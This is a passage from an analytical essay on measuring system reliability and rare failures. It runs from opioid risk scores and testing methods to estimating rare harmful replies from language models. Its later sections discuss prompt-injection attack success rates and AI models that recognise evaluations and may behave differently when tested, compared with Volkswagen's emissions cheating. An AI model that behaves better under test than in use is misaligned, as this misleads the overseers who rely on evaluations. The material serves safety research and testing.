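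A single accuracy figure can hide very poor results on some of these measures. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested a different program, from the medical-records company Epic, on about 700,000 American patients. Over the following year, 2,362 of them had an overdose or received a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The program had rated only 185 of these as high-risk, a recall of 8 per cent, and its precision was 7 per cent. Yet it classified 99.3 per cent of all patients correctly, compared with 99.7 per cent for a program that never flagged anyone, because the great majority of patients were not at risk and it flagged very few of them.

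Compared with flagging nobody, Epic's program identified 185 people in danger and raised 2,480 false alarms, about 13 for each person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what doctors do next. If they only ask a few extra questions, a chance to prevent an overdose justifies 13 unnecessary conversations. If they stop patients' painkillers, a false alarm can itself be a grave error. WIRED cites research on patients with long-term opioid prescriptions, in which stopping the drugs without effective alternative care was associated with nearly triple the risk of a fatal overdose.

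NarxCare's reported precision is much higher, at 75 per cent. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this figure by building models from the company's published description and training them on two large sets of American records. Their models' precision ranged from 1 to 32 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed data or methods, but also say that differences between the data sets limit the comparison.

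A simpler explanation may account for much of the gap. NarxCare's reported recall is 57 per cent and its specificity 81 per cent, so it wrongly flags 19 per cent of patients who are not at risk. If a share s of patients are at risk, then

precision = 0.57s / (0.57s + 0.19(1 − s)).

This equals 75 per cent only if s is one half, which suggests that the company calculated its precision on a sample with equal numbers of at-risk and other patients. The same program has a precision of 3 per cent if one patient in 100 is at risk, and 27 per cent if one in nine is. Those are roughly the shares of at-risk patients in the two sets of records that Wang and colleagues used. Their results therefore don't show that NarxCare performs worse than the company reported. But a doctor who knew only the 75 per cent figure might think that three in four flagged patients were at risk, when the true share could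 be three in 100.

Kathryn's dogs were an unusual cause of a false alarm, but NarxCare probably raised false alarms often. It is therefore a poor example of a reliable system with one rare flaw.

### Reliable enough for what?

Humphreys and Durán disagree about whether a system is still reliable after a grave error. Whether users are justified in relying on it is a separate question. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in 1,000 is equally reliable in a garden shed and in a hospital, but a hospital should not depend on it alone. Whether to rely on a system depends on how often it is right, how much harm its errors do, how useful its correct results are, and what else people could use.

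Once we separate these questions, each philosopher is partly right. Humphreys is right that severity matters, but a grave error may show that failures do more harm than anyone had realised without showing that they happen more often than people thought. That can be a good reason to stop using a system even though its reliability has not changed. Durán is right that a system can remain reliable after a grave error, but that doesn't establish that people should keep using it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which develops computational reliabilism further, is consistent with this, since it holds that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on a system's results, meaning reasons that other considerations can defeat.

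*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) makes the threshold for calling a process reliable rise with the moral stakes. It draws on a well-known example. On Friday you see a long queue at the bank and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. Many people would say that you know it will be open if being wrong would cost you a small fine, but that you need to check if being wrong would be disastrous. Schmidt and Blatt apply this to a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police, where a false belief could put many people in extreme danger, so the rate of true beliefs must be very high.

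They reach the right practical conclusion, but their use of "reliable" implies that the smoke alarm would become unreliable when somebody moved it from the shed to the hospital, even though the alarm itself had not changed. It is clearer to say that the alarm is equally reliable in both places and that the hospital needs a better one.

The idea that higher stakes require stronger evidence is much older than the debate about algorithms. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting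 or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Critics replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they could report a probability and leave the decision to others. Likewise, a tester could report a failure rate and let the hospital decide whether it is low enough. This division of labour is good but incomplete. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) shows that the consequences of error also matter earlier in the work. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examining the livers of exposed rats sometimes disagreed about whether a slide showed a tumour. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours risked exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out risked missing it.

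Testers face similar choices. If a braking system stops a train two metres late on one run in 10,000, they have to decide whether to count that as a failure, and therefore whether the system has a perfect record. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

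### When is a failure rate low enough?

A simple calculation shows how the acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit b, each failure costs C, and failures occur with probability p. The average gain per use is b − pC, so using the system pays only if

p < b/C.

If a failed use brings no benefit, the limit is b/(b + C), which is almost the same when a failure does far more harm than a success does good.

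Suppose the messaging service that misdirects one message in ten million saves the sender a penny per message compared with a phone call. A dentist uses it for appointment reminders, and a misdirected reminder does £100 worth of harm. Then b/C is one in 10,000, so the service is 1,000 times more reliable than it needs to be, and the dentist should use it. A police unit uses the same service to send the addresses of protected witnesses. If a misdirected address could lead to a death, and the unit counts that as a loss of £5 million, b/C is one in 500 million. The unit would lose an average of 50 pence per message to save one penny, so it should phone instead.

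Combined with the rule of three, the rule also implies that each of them needs about 3C/b clean tests for 95 per cent confidence, which is 30,000 for the dentist and 1.5 billion for the police. The police might reasonably want more confidence than that.

When errors differ in severity, the average loss is the sum of each kind's probability times its cost:

average loss = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

Suppose a program makes a trivial error costing £1 in one use in 100, and a grave error costing £10 million in one use in a million. The trivial errors cost an average of one penny per use and the grave errors cost £10. Removing all the trivial errors would raise the accuracy from about 99 per cent to almost 100 per cent, but removing the grave error would save 1,000 times as much money without visibly changing the accuracy. One grave error can therefore outweigh thousands of correct results, and if each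 correct result is worth £1, it would cancel the value of ten million of them.

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, no matter who receives them. Kathryn was harmed by a system that was meant to protect other people as well as her. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing a program's output, but deny that it morally justifies using the output for decisions such as whether to release a prisoner. For that, people must also be able to contest the result and hold someone accountable. This protection can also limit harm, because an error that someone can correct in an afternoon does much less harm than one that lasts for years. When WIRED published its report, about a year after her hospital stay, Kathryn was still trying to clear her record.

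### Losses too rare to see

To use the b/C rule, people have to know how large the losses from failures are. They can learn this from experience if losses do not vary much, but in some systems most of the average loss comes from failures that have never happened. For example, an automated trading program might earn £1 per trade before losses. Each kind of failure in the table is 100 times rarer than the one above it but costs 200 times as much.

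| How often it occurs | Cost of each failure | Average cost per trade | Expected number in 100,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade in 100 | £10 | £0.10 | 1,000 |
| One in 10,000 | £2,000 | £0.20 | 10 |
| One in a million | £400,000 | £0.40 | 0.1 |
| One in 100 million | £80 million | £0.80 | 0.001 |

Failures lose an average of £1.50 per trade, so the program makes a net loss of 50 pence per trade. But a trial of 100,000 trades has about a 90 per cent chance of including neither of the two rarest failures. The owners would then see losses of about 30 pence per trade and conclude that the program makes a profit of 70 pence per trade. They would still have a good estimate of its accuracy, since the two rarest failures together affect only about one trade in a million.

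Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed. If each kind of failure is k times rarer than the previous one and m times as costly, it adds m/k times as much to the average. If m is smaller than k, the contributions shrink, and the failures seen in an ordinary trial account for most of the average loss. If costs rose only 50-fold at each step, for example, the first two rows would account for 15 pence of a total under 20. If m is larger than k, the contributions grow. A fifth row in the table would add £1.60, and if the pattern continued without end, the average loss would be infinite.

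Real losses have a limit because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, although other people may bear the rest. The owners still need to find that limit or impose one. If the exchange automatically cancelled any trade that lost more than £2,000, and the owners paid only that much, the two rarest failures would add almost nothing to the average. The owners could then learn nearly everything they needed from the trial. Without such a limit, a longer trial would help only if it included the rarest failures.

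### When refusing costs more

Refusing to use a system can also do harm, since people must then manage without it or use something else that fails. Suppose a hospital robot picks the wrong medicine once in 100,000 prescriptions, while the staff do so once in 10,000, and the mistakes are equally serious. If the hospital gives up the robot after one fatal mistake, it should expect nine more mistakes in every 100,000 prescriptions. If the alternative has a benefit b₀, a failure rate p₀ and a failure cost C₀, the system is better on average when

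b − pC > b₀ − p₀C₀.

This is a strong reply to Humphreys when the alternative is worse and the possible losses are finite and recoverable, but it also needs evidence of the benefit. NarxCare is supposed to prevent overdose deaths. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, 106,699 people in the United States died of drug overdoses in 2021, most of them after taking an opioid. But *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* found no evidence that NarxCare reduces overdose deaths. Doctors could also read the prescription records without using the risk score. Until someone shows that patients do better with the score than without it, the number of deaths doesn't justify accepting harm to people like Kathryn.

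Judging a system by its average results makes sense only if people can keep going after a failure. A death is final for the person who dies, but a hospital can still compare how many patients would die with and without a machine, and go on treating the others. But a failure that destroys whoever bears it also ends all the later benefits.

Suppose a small firm earns £1 from each drone delivery, and one delivery in a million causes an accident costing £500,000. The firm gains an average of 50 pence per delivery. But if it makes 100,000 deliveries a year and keeps only £50,000 in reserve, it has about a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt each year and a 63 per cent chance within ten years.

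Insurance can make the loss recoverable. An insurer that covers thousands of such firms could charge each of them 60 pence per delivery, pay for the accidents, and leave the firms with a profit of 40 pence per delivery. This works only if the accidents are largely independent. If all the firms use the same software and one faulty update brings down drones across the country on the same morning, the insurer may go bankrupt as well.

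## How can tests reach the rare cases?

The trading program's worst failures were too rare to show up in 100,000 trades. Its owners can reach rare situations much sooner by choosing test cases themselves than by running a longer trial, because nearly all the added trades would be ordinary.

### Covering every combination

Many situations are rare only because several fairly common conditions have to coincide. Suppose a ticket machine crashes when a customer pays with a foreign card, asks for a receipt in Welsh and buys a ticket for a dog. If each of these happens independently in 1% of sales, all three coincide once in a million sales. A sample of real sales will probably miss the fault. A tester could trigger it with a single sale, but doesn't know which three conditions to combine.

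One solution is to cover every combination of a given number of settings, such as every pair. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover every pair: one with all the switches off, and three that each have a different two switches on. Whichever two switches we pick, the four tests include both off, both on, and each one on without the other.

The saving is far greater for larger systems. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a control panel with 34 on-off switches. It has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings, and testing them all at one a second would take more than 500 years. Yet 33 tests cover every combination of three switches, and 85 cover every combination of four. So few are enough because each test sets all 34 switches at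 once, and there are 5,984 ways to pick three of them. For n conditions with v possible values each, the number of tests that cover every combination of t conditions is roughly proportional to

v^t × log n.

Adding more switches therefore costs little, but covering larger combinations, or conditions with many possible values, soon becomes expensive.

All this helps only if a few conditions are usually enough to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions real failures needed. For example, if a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Kuhn and colleagues later reported that 67 per cent of failures in the NASA system needed one condition,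 93 per cent at most two and 98 per cent at most three. Of 109 recalled medical devices, only three had faults that needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. No failure in early versions of a web browser and a web server needed more than six.

The air-bag fault in the National Research Council's report required a combination of three control settings, so any test set covering every three-way combination of the car's control settings would have included it.

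NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but says they cannot guarantee finding every defect. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) write in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that such testing can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing, with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

However, the failure data include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and a failure that needs ten conditions is especially hard to notice or explain. The records of 233 other medical recalls gave too little detail to count the conditions. Programs small enough to test completely provide better evidence, because complete testing finds even complicated faults. NIST mentions several studies in which four-way to six-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though large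 programs may have more complicated faults than small ones.

Combination testing improves the broad-accuracy standard by making "many varied situations" measurable. A developer may run thousands of tests and still miss many combinations. NIST reports that one real test set, for a spacecraft's control software, covered 94 per cent of the two-way combinations but only 67 per cent of the four-way and 54 per cent of the five-way ones.

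But the method covers only the conditions that testers list. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 disaster as a failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal speed greater than Ariane 4's. Testers who listed only Ariane 4 speeds would have missed the failure even if they had tested every combination on their list.

Continuous inputs cause a similar problem, because testers have to pick a few values from a wide range. Kuhn and colleagues describe a cash machine that should allow withdrawals of up to $300. If the programmer writes "less than 300" instead of "at most 300", the machine wrongly refuses a $300 withdrawal. A tester who knows about the limit will try that amount, but one who picks evenly spaced amounts may not. Someone must also know the right result for every test. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may work less well for software in which the order of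 events matters.

The method works least well for learned systems. Programmers usually write rules that mention only a few conditions each, which may explain why a few conditions are usually enough to trigger a fault. A learned image classifier has no such rules. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, attributes the behaviour of AI systems to the interaction of millions of parameters. The input may be a million pixels, and slight changes to thousands of them at once can alter the result. Testers can still combine conditions they can name, such as fog, dusk and a cyclist, but a classifier that recognises one cyclist in fog at dusk may miss another in the same conditions.

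### Finding faults or measuring their rate

If the switch panel passes all 33 tests, its owners still don't know how often it will fail in use. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the testers didn't draw the settings from the operational profile. To estimate a failure rate, they would at least need to know how the tested settings relate to that profile.

Suppose a hotel's booking program fails on 29 February. A tester who tries 300 dates at random has about an 81 per cent chance of missing the fault, since that date comes up only once in 1,461 days. A tester who suspects a problem with leap years will find it with a single test. Here the failure rate can be worked out from the calendar, but people seldom know how common a suspected weak point is. If the tester finds that the program also rejects surnames of one letter, the hotel can't tell from the test whether this will affect one booking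 a year or one a day.

AI developers face the same choice. In red teaming, people or programs search for requests that make a model misbehave. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reveals where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. A search can miss other failures if it covers the wrong requests. Sampling from realistic use, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation, estimates how often failures occur, but the estimate becomes imprecise for the rarest ones.

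Developers should aim tests at suspected weak points to find faults they can fix, and sample situations at random to estimate the failure rate. A tester can do both at once if the tests overrepresent dangerous situations by a known factor, because the tester can then correct the estimate for it.

### Making failures common

Importance sampling is the standard way of doing this. If a failure has a small probability p, then n ordinary trials produce about np failures, and the estimated rate has a typical relative error of

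1 / √(np).

For a failure rate of 10^(−6), getting the error down to 10 per cent takes 10^8 trials, which produce about 100 failures.

Suppose a ferry's loading ramp jams only when both of its sensors ice over, and each ices over independently on one crossing in 1,000. The ramp then jams once in a million crossings. Engineers with a simulator can raise each sensor's chance of icing over to 31.6 per cent, so that both do so on one simulated crossing in ten. Since this makes jams 100,000 times more common than in reality, the engineers count each one as only 1/100,000 of a jam. If 900 simulated crossings produce 90 jams, the estimated rate is

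90 × 10^(−5) / 900 = 10^(−6).

The typical error is again 10 per cent, but after 900 crossings instead of 100 million.

Every jam has the same weight in this example. In general, the weight of a simulated case x is its probability in real use, p(x), divided by its probability in the simulation, q(x), and the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the failures.

If the weights vary widely, a handful of cases may account for most of the sum, and the testers will need many more trials.

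A worse danger is a kind of failure that the testers didn't think of. Suppose the ramp also jams when its motor overheats, which happens once in 100,000 crossings. The simulation makes icing more common but not overheating, so there is about a 99 per cent chance that none of the 900 crossings will include an overheated motor. The engineers will then report about one jam in a million crossings, with an apparent error of 10 per cent, when the true rate is 11 times that. Engineers who run the simulation once will probably get this low estimate. In theory, the method is still right on average over many simulations, because about one in 240 would include an overheated motor on an ice-free crossing and give a rate some 200 times too high.

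In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used importance sampling to test driverless cars. Other drivers rarely do anything that could cause a crash, so most simulated miles of ordinary traffic provide little information. Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous moves at critical moments and drive normally otherwise. To make this training practical, they cut the uneventful stretches out of the data and joined the critical moments together. They weighted the test results according to how people really drive. They also used the method to test a real automated car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles. Their evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

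The weights are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in sharply ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from that cause will be about ten times too low, however many miles the engineers simulate. To address this problem, Xintao Yan and colleagues in the same research group trained simulated vehicles in 2023 on recordings of real traffic, including traffic at a roundabout, so that they would crash and nearly crash about as often as human drivers do. In 2024 Henry Liu and Feng called the general difficulty the "curse of rarity", because even huge driving datasets contain very few dangerous moments to learn from.

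### Reaching a failure in stages

Testers often don't know how to make a failure more common, but they may be able to measure how close each run came to failing. They can then use splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones.

Suppose a delivery drone hits a building once in a million simulated flights, and one flight in ten comes within 20 metres of a building. The testers keep those flights and make copies with small changes, such as a slightly stronger gust of wind. They discard any copy that no longer comes within 20 metres. Perhaps one in ten of the remaining flights comes within 12 metres, so the testers copy those and continue from there. If it takes six such stages to reach a crash, then

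P(crash) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … = (1/10)^6 = 10^(−6).

If the flights are independent, each stage adds 9/N to the square of the relative error, where N is the number of flights per stage. Getting the relative error down to 10 per cent therefore takes 5,400 flights per stage, or 32,400 in all. That is more than the 900 trials in the ferry example, but ordinary sampling would need about 3,000 times as many flights. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same flight resemble one another.

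Splitting works only with a good measure of closeness to failure. On Ariane 5, distance from the planned path would have been useless, because the rocket stayed on course until both units failed. The size of the number that overflowed would have been an excellent measure, but an engineer who knew to track it would have had little need for splitting.

### Rare replies from language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, which are unusually convenient to test. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies, and anyone with full access to the model can calculate the exact probability of each one. A harmful reply may be rare because few people make the request that provokes it, or because the model seldom gives that reply even when they do.

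Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from rare requests without waiting for a harmful reply. They measured the probability that each request in a small test would produce one, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n

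−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where the constants c and k come from the test data.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^(−8) chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^(−6) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 2.5 for the riskiest request in a million, which would get a harmful reply about once in 340 attempts. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful replies.

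Jones and colleagues checked the method with 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the data, was off by an average of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. This difference matters because an underestimate makes a system look safer than it is.

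Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. So the method's forecasts are usually fairly close but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer cannot know in advance which ones will be wrong.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 requests would produce a particular harmful sentence. This chance could be high even when no single request was likely to produce the sentence, because many tiny probabilities add up. Forecasts based on 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

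In another experiment, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under thousands of different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer to within five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when developers would most need an accurate forecast.

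All these forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained, and Jones and colleagues tested them only on requests from the same source. Attackers who change their requests after seeing the model's replies would break the assumption that later requests resemble the tested ones. For most of the work on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, not of every reply that would reveal the same information.

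In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem by estimating how likely a request is to get any harmful reply. They first showed that testing one reply per request is not enough. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to only 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it chose words with some randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them.

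Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so they used importance sampling. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gave harmful replies much more often. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of that size would usually contain no harmful replies at that rate.

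Across Angell and colleagues' tests, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The comparison is weak for the rarest behaviour, though, because they checked their estimates against only 10,000 replies from ordinary sampling. If one of those replies is harmful, the 95 per cent interval for the true probability runs from about 2.5 × 10^(−6) to 5.6 × 10^(−4), so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings.

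Angell and colleagues used the same method to show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. One rewording of a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 per cent. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but many people asking a similar question will together use far more than 25.

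They then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly every question would have had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar questions, but not whether it can predict the risk from new questions.

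In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group in California, published a study of much rarer outputs in a simplified version of the problem. They fed random text to small language models and estimated how often a model would rank one particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. They compared importance sampling, which searched for text that triggered the rare word, with methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity without needing to find such text.

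One of the extrapolation methods splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts, then joins every first part to every second part. A thousand real patterns thus give a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare word. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest words. Importance sampling often found no trigger and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling did better, but they adjusted the estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody testing a real system would have.

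Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activity, measuring closeness by how far the rare word's score fell below the leading word's. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered. They generally did best when an estimate ten times too low was penalized as much as one ten times too high. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it erred on the high side. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer extrapolation for that reason.

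The probabilities in these tests ranged from 10^(−9) to 10^(−5), and researchers estimated the correct values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An output with probability 10^(−9) would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a typical error of 48 per cent. All three models were also tiny by current standards, with one to four layers.

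In 2026 Wilson Wu, Hilton and colleagues estimated a network's output without running it on any inputs. They calculated approximately how the distribution of possible inputs changes as it passes through each layer. This method can be more accurate than sampling, including for some rare events, but so far they have shown this only for networks with random, untrained connections.

Testers of commercial models can often see only the replies. In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often two such models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs, which waste computing power. They used output length to measure how close each prompt came to producing such an output. They started with 1,000 prompts of about 40 words or pieces of words, kept the 10% that gave the longest outputs, and varied those to make the next set.

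On one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally to the target of 20,000. Each of the first three stages had a probability of one in ten, and 33.5 per cent of the last set reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 × 10^(−4).

This took 3,700 runs, in which ordinary sampling would be expected to produce only one output that long. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was about 1.3 per cent after 1,900 runs. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four experiments on other models and found that the results agreed. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

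### Which situations, and which failures?

The prompts in that experiment were close to random strings. Eshra and colleagues generated them from the vocabulary of a small language model, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. They say the results do not estimate how often people will encounter the behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers can still use the results to compare models on the same prompts.

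Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation all need a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each situation. The distribution may come from records of past use, a model of traffic or a program that writes requests. A small statistical error shows only that the testers have estimated the failure rate well for that distribution. If the distribution gives a situation zero probability, they cannot recover the risk by reweighting, because any failure in that situation has a weight of zero. Engineers who simulated San Francisco without power cuts could have tested Waymo's cars for a billion miles and never seen a backlog of requests from cars at dark traffic lights.

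Testers also need to recognise failures, which becomes harder as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge which replies were harmful. Suppose such a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, and the model being tested gives a harmful reply once in a million times. In ordinary sampling, about 99 per cent of the flagged replies will be harmless, and the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. People can remove these false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but they won't find kinds of harm that the judge's instructions left out.

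## What if the system or an opponent reacts to the tests?

When we use an accuracy figure to predict later results, we assume that the situations the system meets in use don't depend on where it is weak, and that it behaves in use as it did under test. The first assumption holds for rain, which makes a supermarket scanner less accurate but falls whether or not the scanner misreads wet barcodes. It may not hold for a shoplifter, who might learn about the problem and wet a barcode on purpose.

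An attacker increases how often a system faces the situations in which it is most likely to fail. A system that recognises a test can fail less often during the test than in the same situation in real use. Developers who train a system to pass a published test may make it more reliable in the tested situations but hardly anywhere else.

### Attackers choose the worst case

Suppose a hotel's door locks take nine-digit codes, and a programming fault makes one wrong code open every door. Guests who mistype their codes at random will hit it about once in a billion mistakes. If the manufacturer tries a million random wrong codes before selling the locks, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a burglar who knows the faulty code can open any door.

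If a share a of all wrong codes come from burglars who know the fault, then

failure rate = (1 − a) × 10^(−9) + a.

With one such entry in 100,000, the failure rate is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate for honest guests. Almost all the failures come from those entries, so once burglars knew the code, making the fault a thousand times rarer among random codes would barely change the total.

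Rarity makes the fault harder to find, but how much harder depends on how the burglar searches, even though the lock's accuracy figure stays the same. A burglar who stands at a door and tries one code a second will need about 16 years on average, while one who buys the same lock and connects it to a computer that tries a million codes a second will need about eight minutes and can then share the code with everyone else.

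AI developers face this problem when they protect agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as answering e-mail or browsing the web. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page or message that the agent will read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, states that Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of such attacks in an internal test. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimates were 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

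The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but a high average can still leave a substantial risk. If each attempt independently has a 0.6 per cent chance of success, the agent withstands 99.4 per cent of attempts. Yet at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 9 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 about 45 per cent of the time. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each attempt and can concentrate on the tasks where the agent is weakest.

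OpenAI uses a stricter measure for attackers who adapt during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A fixed list of attacks is less informative. OpenAI's list came from programs instructed to defeat its earlier models, so those models could be expected to do worse on it than Astra, and they did. Half the list came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, which is a sensible way to check that Astra had not merely learned to refuse familiar attacks. But a real attacker will look for weaknesses in Astra itself, which attacks designed against earlier models may miss.

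### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a system that behaved differently under test. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation accusing Volkswagen of installing software that detected this procedure from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

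When software in some Volkswagen cars detected an emissions test, it ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs, at full effect. On the road it made the controls less effective, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

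More laboratory tests would have made regulators more confident, but they still would not have known how the cars performed on the road. By the rule of three, a thousand clean results in a row would have shown only that the cars rarely broke the limit on rollers. The road tests succeeded because the software could not distinguish a drive with instruments in the boot from any other drive.

### Models that recognise evaluations

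Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test. A language model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because a model that is good at interpreting text can also notice signs that a scenario is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, often recognised tests.

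Signs that models recognise tests have become more frequent. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. The figure rose to 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest level. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But because Apollo had just three days for its work and Astra showed high awareness of being evaluated, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

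OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about as well on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground.

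That conclusion depends on how recognising a test affects what the model does. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test. If it misbehaves at a rate m when it suspects nothing and at a rate m₀ when it recognises a test, then

measured rate = (1 − r)m + r·m₀.

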